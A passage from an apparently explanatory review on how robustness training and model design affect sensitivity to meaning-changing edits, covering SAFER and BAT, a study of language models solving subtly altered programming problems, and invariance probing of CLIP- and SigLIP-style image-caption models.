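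The word lists may explain part of SAFER's result. Chen and colleagues took synonyms from ordinary word vectors, in which opposites often lie close together. If some opposites got into the lists, SAFER's training taught the model to ignore the difference in meaning. A cleaner list might reduce this problem without changing the method. The type of change matters too, since SAFER's training also made models worse at noticing added or removed negations on QQP but had no significant effect of this kind on MNLI.

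BAT reduced both kinds of error compared with ordinary training, so reducing one doesn't have to increase the other. It was still less robust to synonym substitutions than SAFER. Chen and colleagues took the antonyms for both training and testing from WordNet, so part of the gain may come from learning particular word pairs. Unlike Welbl and colleagues, they did not test on a separate list.

### Tests of newer models

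Large language models also treat important changes as harmless. Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, altered 50 programming problems, had six models solve them, and ran the resulting programs against the original tests. A program that passed after an important change had solved the original problem instead of the altered one. When the change reversed a key word, such as "max" to "min", 46% of the programs still passed. Replacing a descriptive function name with a neutral one reduced this to 34%, which suggests the models had relied on the name to recognise a familiar problem.

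The other 54% may not have solved the new problem, since an ordinary mistake can also make a program fail the old tests. Models with step-by-step reasoning were no better at noticing the reversed words. The experiment didn't compare models with and without adversarial training, so it can't show that robustness training caused these errors.

*Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares models that score how well a caption fits an image. Several large CLIP-style models scored paraphrases about the same as the original captions, and scored captions with a changed meaning clearly lower. Models from the SigLIP family did worse on both tests, and some scored the correct caption higher than the changed one only about half the time. Among these models, those with more stable scores under rewording also distinguished changes in meaning better.
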